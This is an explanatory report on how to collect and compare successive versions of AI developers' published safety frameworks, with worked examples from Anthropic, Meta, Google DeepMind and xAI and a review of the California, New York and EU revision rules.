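# Tracking how AI developers' published safety commitments change over time

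## What developers publish and why revisions matter

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents on how they will test those models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find one. The documents cover severe risks such as help with making biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and a model escaping human control. Companies began writing them voluntarily in 2023, and some revise them often. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counts nine public versions of the policy published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

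Tracking safety commitments means comparing versions of a company's safety documents to find out which promises it has strengthened, weakened or dropped. Most of the material is public, but the work is fiddly because changing one verb can loosen a promise, a missing promise may have moved to another document, and the company may not mention either change in its announcement.

### The documents

The central document is the safety framework, a developer's public policy on severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). A framework covers future models as well as current ones, and it stays in force until the developer replaces it. It usually carries a version number or a date, which makes it the easiest of these documents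 to follow over time.

A model card or system card accompanies one model and reports that model's tests, limits and safeguards. The card for the next model is a new document and only loosely a new version of the old one, so Zhu left cards out of the study. Cards still matter to a tracker because a test that a developer reported for one model can be missing from the card for its successor.

The rest are policy statements. Usage policies list what customers may not do with a model. Public pledges are promises that a company makes alone or with others, often at a summit. Many of these statements are on ordinary web pages without a version number, and the company can overwrite them at any time.

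A tracker follows commitments across revisions. A commitment is a statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". The definition includes statements that use "may" because a weakening from "must" to "may" is the sort of change a tracker is meant to detect.

### How a framework works

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to take a certain action if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability. Each commitment needs a capability threshold, a test that shows whether a model has crossed it, and a consequence.

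For example, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sets a threshold called "High" for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 already offered. OpenAI tests for this with evaluations designed to draw out the model's full capabilities. It does not deploy a model that has reached "High" until safeguards have sufficiently minimized the risk. A further threshold, "Critical", requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

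A developer can weaken one part of its framework without changing the others. As hypothetical examples, OpenAI could replace "novice" with "expert" in the threshold, so that a model would have to be much more capable to meet it. It could run the tests once a year instead of before every release, or promise only to "consider" safeguards before deployment. Each edit would take a few words and leave the framework looking much the same.

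Some frameworks never had all the parts. In the December 2025 edition of its comparison, METR found capability thresholds in nine of twelve frameworks (all but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA), conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. A commitment with no trigger is harder to track because it has fewer details that could visibly change.

### From the first policies to twelve frameworks

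METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a pledge to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. Four more companies joined later.

By December 2025, twelve of those twenty had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to the index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight had published no framework (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI), IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhu still used the figure of twelve in September 2026. By then, seven of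 the twelve had issued at least two labeled versions that could be compared.

### Why revisions need their own scrutiny

Someone who reads only the current version of a framework will treat commitments that have already been weakened as the baseline. Suppose a developer first promises to test its models every three months, then every six months, and finally "regularly". Someone who reads only the third version has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Someone who compares it with the second sees a modest loss of precision. Readers need all three versions to see that the developer has dropped a firm schedule.

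Most published assessments of frameworks do not supply that sequence. Zhu's review found that each assessment scores a framework at one moment. In the most thorough one, Stelling and colleagues graded twelve developers against 65 criteria. They also listed the changes made by two developers that revised their frameworks during the study, and warned that without changelogs an outsider cannot tell adaptation from weakening.

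That distinction is hard to draw because revising a framework is often the right thing to do. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for revisions because, according to METR, developers come to understand the risks better and refine their tests. Holding a company to its old wording would preserve a mistake if a test turned out to measure the wrong thing, or if a threshold written in 2023 was too vague for anyone to say whether a 2026 model had crossed it.

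On the other hand, a company whose next model is about to cross one of its thresholds has an obvious motive to move the threshold. It can also describe the change as a lesson learned, and the edit may be identical. Readers can usually tell the direction of the change from the text, meaning whether the new wording requires less of the developer than the old. Judging whether the developer had a good reason takes other evidence, such as what replaced the old promise, what explanation the company gave, and which models it was about to release. Careful readers with the same evidence can still disagree, as they did over version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy in February 2026. It is therefore better for a tracker to record the direction first and discuss the reason separately.

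### What the law requires when a framework changes

Frameworks began as voluntary documents. California, New York and the European Union have since attached legal duties to them, and each has a rule on revision.

California's rule is part of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a framework on its website, comply with it, and review it at least once a year, updating it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and "a justification for that modification within 30 days". The framework must also describe how the developer updates it, including any criteria that trigger an update.

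The wording leaves gaps for anyone tracking changes. As Zhu points out, the act does not define "material modification", so the developer initially decides whether the duty applies. The justification explains why the framework changed, but the section does not require the developer to list what changed or keep the previous version online for comparison. Developers may also redact the published text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must describe the redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. The thirty-day duty covers only frameworks. SB 53 also requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, which a developer may include in a system card, but the section does not require the developer to explain later edits to that report.

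Penalties reach $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). They apply to large developers that fail to publish a required document or to comply with their own frameworks. The penalty for noncompliance may give developers some reason to make fewer or softer promises, because it applies only to promises they still make.

The European rule is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code through which companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, and its wording on revision is more specific than California's. Signatories must assess their framework every twelve months from the date they place the model on the market, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a serious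 incident, has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or their adherence to it. The assessment must cover whether the framework still suits the risks and whether the company has followed it. Every update must carry a version number, a date and a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". The company must give the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, unredacted access to the update within five business days of approving it internally.

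"How and why" requires more than a justification, but the Code sets no level of detail, and Zhu reads it as stopping short of a duty to identify each changed commitment. Limited access is a larger problem for outsiders. The AI Office receives the full framework, while the public is entitled only to a summarized version and updates to it, with sensitive commercial information removed, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A changelog can therefore satisfy the Code without being available to public trackers.

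Coverage is also partial. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists six of the twelve developers with published frameworks as signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A seventh, xAI, signed only the safety chapter. Meta, NVIDIA, Naver, G42 and Magic are not on the list.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds a revision duty largely copied from California's. It repeats, almost word for word, the requirements to review the framework yearly and to publish changes with a justification within thirty days. It applies to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's law uses "approaches",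 a difference that could matter. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The New York act is also the rule that changed most in 2026. The governor signed one version on December 19, 2025 and a negotiated replacement on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version called for a "safety and security protocol" instead of the framework and transparency report, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of early December 2026 it is not yet binding.

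California's thirty-day duty had not changed when Zhu described it in September 2026. Constantin's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training, but that request did not concern framework revisions. On September 9, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI laws that deal with auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the National Law Review reports that the obligations for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, kept their original timetable.

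Because of these duties, some developers now keep a second framework, written for regulators. According to the tracking site ConductAtlas, OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices line up with SB 53 and the EU Code. Zhu notes that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework commits it to a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update, which is close to the wording of the California statute. A developer can therefore remove a promise from its better-known framework but keep it in the other, so a tracker has to read both. Whether the legal duties have made revisions easier to see is a separate, empirical question.

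### The steps of tracking

The tracker first collects every version of a document, with dates and saved copies, along with any companion documents to which a commitment might have moved. For each pair of consecutive versions (a version pair), a coder lists the commitments in the older text and looks for their counterparts in the newer one. The coder then records whether the developer kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated each commitment, and searches the newer text for new ones. A change counts as material only if it changes what a commitment requires. For each material change, the coder checks whether someone who had read only the developer's published account of the revision would know about it. A second coder, human or language model, repeats the classification using the same written rules without seeing the first coder's answers. The tracker measures how often the two agree,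 settles the disputed cases, and publishes the old and new passages side by side so that readers can check the result.

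## Collecting every version of a document

Collecting every version of a document takes more care than downloading whatever is online. A tracker who misses a version will attribute the changes from two revisions to one, and may never notice a correction if the corrected file is saved in place of the original. The main example here is the corpus Zhu assembled in September 2026, which covers all twelve developers with a published framework.

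### Establishing which versions exist

Zhu listed each developer's versions before downloading anything. Zhu checked the developer's own framework page and version history first, then its announcement posts, then the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library whose Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of web pages. A third-party index such as METR's can help identify possible versions, but Zhu never accepted a secondary source as the only evidence that a version existed.

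Some developers make it easy to find earlier versions. Anthropic's policy page (2026) gives the effective date of each version of the RSP and links to redlines for several of them. Researchers still need to record when the list itself was last updated, because newer versions may be missing. The list updated on May 26, 2026 ended at version 3.3, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8.

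Zhu also never inferred a version from a gap in the numbering, since a gap doesn't always mean that a version is missing. For example, Meta probably never published a version 1.0 of its framework, even though the first public text is numbered 1.1. Meta (2025) described that text as "the first iteration of our Frontier AI Framework", and the change log in its 2026 successor also lists it as the initial version.

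### Saving each file

Zhu stored every file as the developer published it, along with a plain-text extraction, a cryptographic hash and a record of its source. The corpus also includes the developer's account of each revision, if there is one.

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program calculates from the contents of a file. Zhu used SHA-256, which produces a 64-character hash from a file of any length. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and the method is designed so that nobody can feasibly build a second file with the same hash. If a reader downloads a framework again and gets the hash that Zhu recorded, the two files are identical. If the hash differs, the developer may have replaced the file, and the reader should compare the texts.

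Anyone can hash a forgery, so a matching hash doesn't prove who wrote a file or when it went online. The provenance record is needed for that. A copy from the Internet Archive helps because a third party has recorded the address and date. Different hashes don't always mean different wording, because exporting the same document to PDF twice can change the file. Zhu also checked nine passages that Stelling and colleagues had quoted with page references, and all nine matched the stored files.

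Extracting the text introduces errors. The original PDF of version 2 of OpenAI's framework had one passage overlaid on itself, so the extracted text contained it twice. In the first version of Microsoft's framework, a rendering fault turned "low or" into "lor". A program that compares files will report such defects as edits. Extraction can also hide edits. When Google DeepMind corrected a link in its framework, the new address did not appear in the extracted text. A tracker should therefore keep the original file as well as the text.

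Web pages also contain menus and news, so a page can change when the policy does not. The July 17, 2026 entry in ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026) records a change to Meta's framework, but only a headline in the "Related News" section had been replaced. ConductAtlas graded the change as low, but a tracker who isolates the policy text before comparing versions would not have to review it.

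### What Zhu's corpus contains

The manifest, which is the inventory of the corpus, has 52 rows. Forty-three are framework files: 31 labeled versions, nine replacements that carry the same label or address as an earlier file, and three Korean-language texts from Naver. The other nine are companion documents.

Zhu collected 35 of the files from developers' own sites and 14 from the Internet Archive, but could not retrieve the remaining three. Those three are all early versions of one companion document, so Zhu found a file for every known version of each framework. The paper's text also counts one file from a gated portal, which would bring the total to 53, so the manifest is the safer guide.

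A collected file may not contain a document's full text. For Naver's 2024 framework, Zhu had only an English summary page to compare with the complete 2026 version. Some commitments that look new in the 2026 version may therefore have been in the 2024 framework already.

### Files replaced under the same name

The nine replacements are the hardest changes to catch, because the developer altered the text without changing the version number or announcing a new document. Zhu gives each one its own row. Two people who downloaded "version 1.1" of Meta's framework a month or two apart could have different documents, and the manifest lists the same official date, February 3, 2025, for both.

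| Framework | Date of replacement file | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Magic, version 1.0 | July 2024 | Baseline scores used to explain a testing trigger |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | November 2024 | A link added to the changelog |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | February 2025 | Spelling of a contributor's surname |
| Microsoft, version 1 | February 2025 | Broken text rendering |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | March 2025 | A page added to record a corrected link |
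| Meta, version 1.1 | March 2025 | Scope, a release condition and minor wording |
| Anthropic, version 2.1 | April 2025 | A line missing from the table of contents |
| OpenAI, version 2 | June 2025 | Punctuation and a duplicated passage |
| xAI, August 2025 version | August 2025 | "AISI" removed from a list of organizations |

Most of these replacements are routine. xAI deleted text about the organizations with which the topics for a biological-weapons filter "were identified". That seems to be more than a typo fix, but Zhu did not count it as material. In the text, Zhu calls two of the replacements material, and the detailed table in the appendix lists both material changes under a single file, Meta's.

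So eight of the nine replacements left every commitment unchanged. Finding the one that changed a commitment required comparing all nine with the old files, because a file's hash changes whether an edit corrects a surname or narrows a commitment's scope. The nine replacements superseded eight originals, since DeepMind replaced the same document twice. Seven of those eight came from the Internet Archive, so a tracker who relied only on developers' sites would have had almost nothing to compare.

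### Meta's replacement of March 2025

In the scope section of Meta's February text, the framework covers forthcoming models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The replacement, which Zhu dates to March 28, omits "match or". If Meta then built a model exactly as capable as a competitor's best, the framework's tests and thresholds would apply to it under the February wording but not under the March wording. The deletion affects every commitment in the document, although the sentences that state those commitments could stay unchanged.

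Meta may simply have fixed an inconsistency. The February text contradicted itself, because the glossary at the end already defined frontier AI as models that "exceed" the most advanced ones. The other material change, to the condition under which Meta would not release a model, fits this reading. The February text tied that condition to uplift toward "a catastrophic outcome" in one passage and toward "a threat scenario" in the table of thresholds. The replacement uses "a threat scenario" in both places.

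This makes bad faith less likely, but the change still matters because someone who read the February scope section had good reason to think that a model matching the frontier was covered. It makes sense to record the change as a narrowing and put the glossary definition next to it.

Meta's later change log does not help a reader find the edit. The log appears in version 2, which Meta published in April 2026 as the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and has entries only for February 3, 2025 and April 7, 2026. It also gives the old definition as models that "exceed" the most advanced ones, which matches the original glossary but leaves out the original scope section.

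The choice of file also affects how much version 2 seems to expand coverage. Its new definition covers models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, and some models that are only as advanced as one Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards. This is clearly wider coverage than in the March file, but part of it restores coverage that was in the February scope section and that Meta later dropped.

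### Companion documents

To catch promises that had moved out of a framework, Zhu also listed nine versions of companion documents and retrieved six. Eight of the nine are Anthropic's: four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), two of a roadmap of safety goals, and two of a policy on reporting violations of the RSP. The ninth is OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

In version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic promised plans for auditing its security program, including independent validation and testing by expert red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic dropped the passage in version 3.0. Zhu first recorded the commitment as removed, then changed the record to relocated because the FCF states that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Someone who had collected only the RSP would have had no reason to change the record.

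The documents' dates also matter. Zhu did not use OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework to account for promises missing from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI published it thirteen months after that version.

#### Why Anthropic has two frameworks

Anthropic published the FCF in December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect. According to its announcement, the FCF is the company's compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations. The RSP "will remain our voluntary safety policy" and describes what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from the law.

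The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies, objects to this arrangement. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay on the project's findings, Gallagher argues that Anthropic could have used the RSP to comply with the law. Instead, it wrote the FCF, a much thinner document that defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. As a result, only the vague commitments are enforceable, while the detailed ones remain voluntary. Gallagher adds that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows the FCF, because the company designed it to be easy to pass.

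Anthropic does not appear to have replied directly, and its December announcement comes closest to an answer. Keeping the two documents separate has some merit, because penalties can discourage ambitious promises and a voluntary policy may therefore go further than a binding one. But Anthropic also says in the announcement that SB 53 ensures developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". If the RSP is voluntary, that assurance applies mainly to the FCF, and the promises Gallagher cares about most were in the RSP. Anthropic dropped one of them, the commitment to pause development, two months after the announcement. A tracker therefore needs to record which document contains each commitment, since moving a commitment from one to the other can change its legal force.

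#### The withdrawn versions

The archive's only gaps are in the FCF. Version 2, dated July 24, 2026, includes a changelog that goes back to the first version, from December 2025. According to the changelog, Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four risk categories in March. It revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons in June, and the one for automated research again in July. When Zhu collected the documents, the three earlier versions were no longer on the portal that hosts the FCF. Readers can therefore learn that Anthropic changed these thresholds, but not what they were before or whether the new ones require less.

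The gap also weakens the security audit example. The FCF passage that Zhu matched to the old promise comes from the July version, five months after RSP 3.0 dropped the promise. Without the version that was current in February, nobody can confirm from the corpus that the promise moved then. It may have been missing from both documents for a while. If a reader saved the first version in December, that copy could settle the question, although a hash could not show that the copy was authentic.

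### What carries over from privacy policies

Researchers who study privacy policies faced many of these problems earlier and on a far larger scale. For *Privacy Policies over Time*, Amos, Acar and colleagues (2021) assembled 1,071,488 English-language policies from more than 130,000 websites, using Wayback Machine copies that go back to the 1990s. Zhu calls their study the closest methodological precedent.

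For each website and each half-year, Amos and colleagues took the archived homepage closest to the middle of the period and followed its link to the privacy policy. They stripped out sidebars and footers and kept the text with its headings and links. A classifier then discarded pages that were not privacy policies. In a test on hand-labeled pages, 97.9% of the pages it accepted were privacy policies, and it found 94.2% of the policies in the test set.

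Starting from the homepage is worth copying because policies move to new addresses. For *PolicyLR* (2024), a study of app privacy policies, researchers looked for texts from before 2018. Several of the current addresses had not existed in 2017, so they found the old policies by going through archived homepages by hand. Searching the archive only for a framework's current address can likewise miss earlier versions.

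A framework tracker also needs to distinguish a document that never existed from one that the search missed, as Amos and colleagues did. Their crawler retrieved a document for only about a quarter of the archived homepages. They inspected 100 random cases of each common type of failure and estimated that crawler errors caused missing policies in only about 2% of all snapshots. In most of the other failures, the homepage had no policy link or the archive had no copy of the policy from that period. Zhu's manifest helps with this distinction by giving each missing file its own row.

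Releasing the collection also let other researchers use it. Amos and colleagues had received more than 80 requests for access by the time they published, and they built a tool on GitHub, a site for sharing code and files, that shows how each policy changed. *More Data Types More Problems* (2023) used the finished corpus to study how privacy policies had changed in complexity and stability. Zhu has likewise released the framework corpus, with a public list of corrections and a rule that when a document is replaced, the new one gets its own row and the old row stays.

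Sampling one copy per half-year is reasonable for 130,000 websites but too infrequent for safety commitments. Anthropic put four versions of the RSP into effect between February and May 2026, and such a sample would have kept one of them. Amos and colleagues also counted an update as significant only when two consecutive texts were at most 95% similar. That filter suits a study of broad trends, but it would have excluded the deletion of "match or" from Meta's framework. With twelve developers, a tracker can save every version and read every difference.

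## Finding each commitment and judging whether it weakened

Once every version is on file, a coder can compare them. Zhu compared twelve version pairs from seven developers and produced 710 rows, most of them holding an old passage, its counterpart and a code for how the two compare. The rules for assigning these codes matter because two careful people can read the same pair of sentences and disagree about whether the developer now promises less. They can also disagree about whether the two sentences should be paired.

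### What counts as a commitment

Zhu counts a sentence as a commitment if the developer is its grammatical subject and it either uses a verb of commitment, even one as weak as "consider", or describes a practice in the present tense. The subject can be "we", the company's name or a named internal role. Conditional promises count too.

Zhu ranks present-tense statements with "must" and "will" because a reader can fairly expect a practice described in a standing policy to continue for as long as the policy does. For example, Google writes in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), "We conduct a risk assessment for the first external deployment" of a new frontier model. If the present tense ranked lower, a coder would record a lost promise whenever a developer rewrote "we will test" as "we test".

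The codebook excludes sentences that describe risks, define terms, set out other parties' duties or report the result of a past test. Read literally, it would also exclude some of the most important promises. Developers often write promises in the passive, such as DeepMind's "the safety case will be updated", and these would be excluded because the developer is not the grammatical subject. DeepMind's capability thresholds would be excluded as definitions. Zhu sensibly coded both, but another team that followed the written rule exactly would start from a different list of commitments. Zhu's reliability checks do not show how much this matters, because the full re-runs all started from his existing list.

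The number of weakenings recorded also depends on how finely a coder divides the text. If a developer lists four steps it will take in an emergency and later changes "will" to "may" in all four, one coder could record a single weakening and another four.

Each commitment then goes into one of nine categories. The first six in the table concern evidence, meaning how the developer will find out and show whether a model is dangerous. The counts are Zhu's totals of material changes, including new commitments.

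| Category | What the commitment covers | Material changes |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of evaluation | Which capabilities or risks the developer tests for | 30 |
| Trigger and threshold | When it tests, and which result counts as crossing a line | 69 |
| Method | How it runs the tests | 65 |
| Third-party involvement | Outside testers, audits and government access | 20 |
| Disclosure | What it publishes about tests, to whom and when | 47 |
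| Consequence | What it must do after a given result | 60 |
| Governance | Who decides and who oversees | 86 |
| Security | How it protects its models from theft | 34 |
| Mitigation | Safeguards that do not depend on a test result | 69 |

### Finding the counterpart

For each commitment in the older version, the coder looks for the passage in the newer one that covers the same category and the same object. A passage still matches if its wording or section number has changed. The coder then assigns one of six outcomes: retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. "Relocated" means the commitment now appears only in a companion document or in a section of non-binding recommendations.

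Whether a commitment is coded as removed or weakened can depend on which part of the new policy it is compared with. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP set two triggers for a comprehensive assessment of a model. One was a fourfold increase in "Effective Compute", a measure that combines the computing power behind a model with improvements in training methods. The other was six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Neither trigger is in version 3.0, so Zhu's first pass recorded the commitment as removed. Two of three re-runs matched the commitment to Anthropic's new schedule, a Risk Report every three to six months, and Zhu changed the code to weakened.

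"Weakened" seems a better code than "removed", which would suggest that Anthropic had stopped promising regular assessments, but the case isn't clear-cut. If Anthropic made a sudden leap in capability a month after its last report, the old trigger would have required a new assessment, while the new schedule alone would not. But a report every three months would come sooner than an assessment prompted by six months of fine-tuning.

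A missed match can also distort the overall result. Suppose a developer moves its promise of quarterly tests to another section and makes the tests monthly. A coder who finds the new passage records one strengthening, but a coder who misses it records one removal and one addition. Because Zhu groups removals with weakenings and leaves additions out of the direction figures, the mistake would count an improvement as a decline. The missed matches in Zhu's printed examples did less harm. The re-runs found counterparts for promises that the first pass had recorded as removed from OpenAI's and Naver's frameworks, but the new text required less in both cases, so the changes still counted as declines. For instance, OpenAI's promise to enable outside research and government access remains only as a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation.

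### Why a text comparison is not enough

A program could highlight every edit much faster than a human coder, but the coder would still have to do most of the work. When Zhu traced the small revision of the RSP from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline showed fifteen blocks of changed text without marking which were editorial and which were material. Six were editorial, such as the new date, and the other nine together made five material changes.

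The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. Under version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework, a model that has reached a misuse threshold poses an acceptable risk "if, for example," the company judges its safeguards sufficient. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) drops the words "for example", which turns the examples into conditions. By contrast, when DeepMind moved AI research from its misuse section to a separate one in version 3.0, a program comparing the versions would have marked whole paragraphs as deleted and inserted, including sentences that barely changed.

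Zhu also considered tracking only the verbs of obligation, which a program could do fairly well. He rejected the idea because most material changes in the corpus altered something else, such as the scope of a promise, the people responsible for it or the consequence of a test.

### Judging the direction

Zhu treats a change as material if it alters at least one of six things: the scope of the commitment, its threshold or trigger, the actor, the strength of the obligation, the scope of disclosure, or the consequence. Meta's deletion of "match or" altered scope. A developer that starts running a test itself instead of hiring an outside organization has changed the actor. Rewording at the same strength, typographical corrections, and updated cross-references do not count.

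For the strength of an obligation, Zhu uses a ladder with four rungs:

- "must", "will", "commit to", and present-tense statements of practice
- "intend to", "aim to", "expect to"
- "may", "could", "consider"
- "recommend", "encourage"

A move down the ladder is a weakening even if the rest of the sentence stays the same.

Zhu judges deletions from a list by the words that introduce it. If a developer promises to test for several risks, "including" cyberattacks, and later deletes the word "cyberattacks", Zhu counts the deletion as material, because the developer had committed to testing for cyberattacks, even if the list was incomplete. If the developer had written "for example" or "such as", the deletion would not count, because removing an illustration doesn't change the underlying promise.

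Some changes weaken a commitment in one way and strengthen it in another. Under version 1.1 of Meta's framework, the company would not release a model that had reached its "high" risk threshold. Under version 2, it can deploy such a model once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate, but it also needs strong additional evidence that those safeguards would withstand attacks. Zhu codes changes like this as weakened and flags them as mixed. This rule suits a tracker meant mainly to catch lost promises, but it raises the count of weakened commitments, so the results without the flagged rows matter too.

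### DeepMind's revision of September 2025

DeepMind's move from version 2.0 to 3.0 is a good test of these rules because two studies examined it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, listed changes they considered weakenings, and Zhu turned several of them into worked examples for coders.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) set a threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, Google dropped "can or" and "(e.g. 2x)", and replaced "2020-2024 rates" with "historical rates". Both studies describe the missing benchmark as a loss.

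This coding is hard to reconcile with Zhu's rule on lists, since "e.g." marks the figure as an illustration. The best defense of it is that "2x" was the only indication of what "substantially" meant. Zhu exempts changes to examples only when they leave the rule itself unaltered, and an example that supplies the only number in a threshold is arguably part of the rule. Stating this explicitly would make the codebook clearer. The same problem arises with two other lists that DeepMind dropped, introduced with "such as" and "information like". Zhu coded both removals as weakenings.

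Deleting "can or" is a stronger reason to call the threshold weaker. Under the old wording, a model could reach the threshold before anyone had used it to speed up research, whereas now the acceleration must already have happened. DeepMind still sets alert thresholds meant to flag a model before it gets that far, so the deletion may matter less in practice. The change to "historical rates" makes the threshold easier to reach if the comparison includes slower years before 2020, and harder if it includes faster years after 2024.

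A safety case is a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptably low. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that after deployment the safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" and revised threat models. In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The verb changed from the strongest level to the third strongest, and the promise became conditional. However, Google also added a sentence promising to submit material updates for internal review. A coder could treat the two sentences as one commitment and record a mixed change, or treat them separately and record a weakening and an addition.

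Matching each commitment to its counterpart in the earlier version matters most for the named councils. According to Stelling and colleagues, DeepMind replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function", and Zhu describes the change the same way. But in version 2.0, the councils were examples of the bodies that would approve DeepMind's response plan when a model set off an alert. The body that reviewed safety cases was already unnamed. In version 3.0, the "appropriate governance function" reviews safety cases, so very little changed on that point. However, DeepMind removed the statement that anyone had to approve the response plan, which is a more serious weakening than the loss of three names.

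Version 2.0 also had DeepMind's AGI Safety Council review the implementation of the framework "periodically". Version 3.0 doesn't name the governance bodies responsible, but it has them review an assessment of the company's adherence at least once a year.

DeepMind strengthened other commitments in the same revision. Version 2.0 required an adequate safety case before DeepMind made a model generally available. Version 3.0 requires one before external deployments and, for models that can accelerate AI research, before large-scale internal use. Zhu recorded 17 weakenings, seven strengthenings and eight additions between the two versions.

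### xAI's revision of August 2025

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, published a draft in February 2025 and a finished version in August. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), the company explained what it would do if it learned of an imminent and seriously harmful event. It "would immediately notify" law enforcement, cut off the accounts involved, temporarily shut down a system that was too dangerous to keep running, and hold a post-mortem afterward. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the August version, each of these is something that the company "may" do, and it notifies law enforcement only if it decides that this is warranted.

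"Would" is not on Zhu's ladder, but here it is the conditional form of "will", so the wording for the steps fell from the top rung to the third. The February draft was less firm about these steps than "would" suggests, because xAI introduced them with "including potentially". The firm part was the general promise that the company "would take steps to stop or prevent that event", and in August that "would" also became "may".

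The February draft also promised that "both internal and qualified external red teams" would test Grok's safeguards. Stelling and colleagues compared this with an August sentence saying that xAI may give outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications. But the draft already had an almost identical sentence, also with "may", which is the natural counterpart. To settle the point, Zhu added a codebook note that matches the testing promise to a different August sentence. The note does not quote that sentence, but a likely candidate is xAI's statement that it continually evaluates how well its safeguards resist attack, which does not mention external testers. Both studies conclude that xAI weakened the promise. With the wrong match, however, a coder would have no counterpart left for the February sentence about unredacted versions and might wrongly record it as removed.

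The August version is stronger in other respects. The February draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", so its promise of external red-teaming did not cover any model that xAI had built or was building. The August version covers current models. In February, xAI said it intended to implement certain security standards, and in August it said it "has implemented" them.

xAI also replaced placeholders with real thresholds. In February, it had written "X%" next to each test, with a possible figure in brackets. In August, xAI set two limits for deployment. A model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Zhu counted 17 weakenings, ten strengthenings and seven additions in this revision.

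A firm threshold may still protect very little. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", the danger that a powerful model acts against its developers' intentions with disastrous results. Even so, a coder should record xAI's new MASK threshold as a strengthening, because the codes measure how tightly a developer has bound itself, not how much safer anyone is. The same reasoning applies when a developer removes a threshold. In June 2026, xAI replaced the MASK limit with a qualitative standard, and Zhu recorded a weakening. If ailabwatch is right, the public lost little protection, but it can no longer check xAI against a number.

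### Where the ladder is unreliable

Zhu bases the ladder on the legal distinction between mandatory and permissive words, which Scalia and Garner describe in *Reading Law* (2012), a treatise on interpreting legal texts. That distinction supports ranking "must" above "may", but it gives much less support for placing "intend", "aim" and "expect" between them, because these verbs neither impose a duty nor grant a permission. Zhu cites no linguistic research on how readers rank these verbs, so their placement rests on his own judgment. The placement is reasonable, but a change from "will" to "may" is better evidence of weakening than a change from "will" to "aim to".

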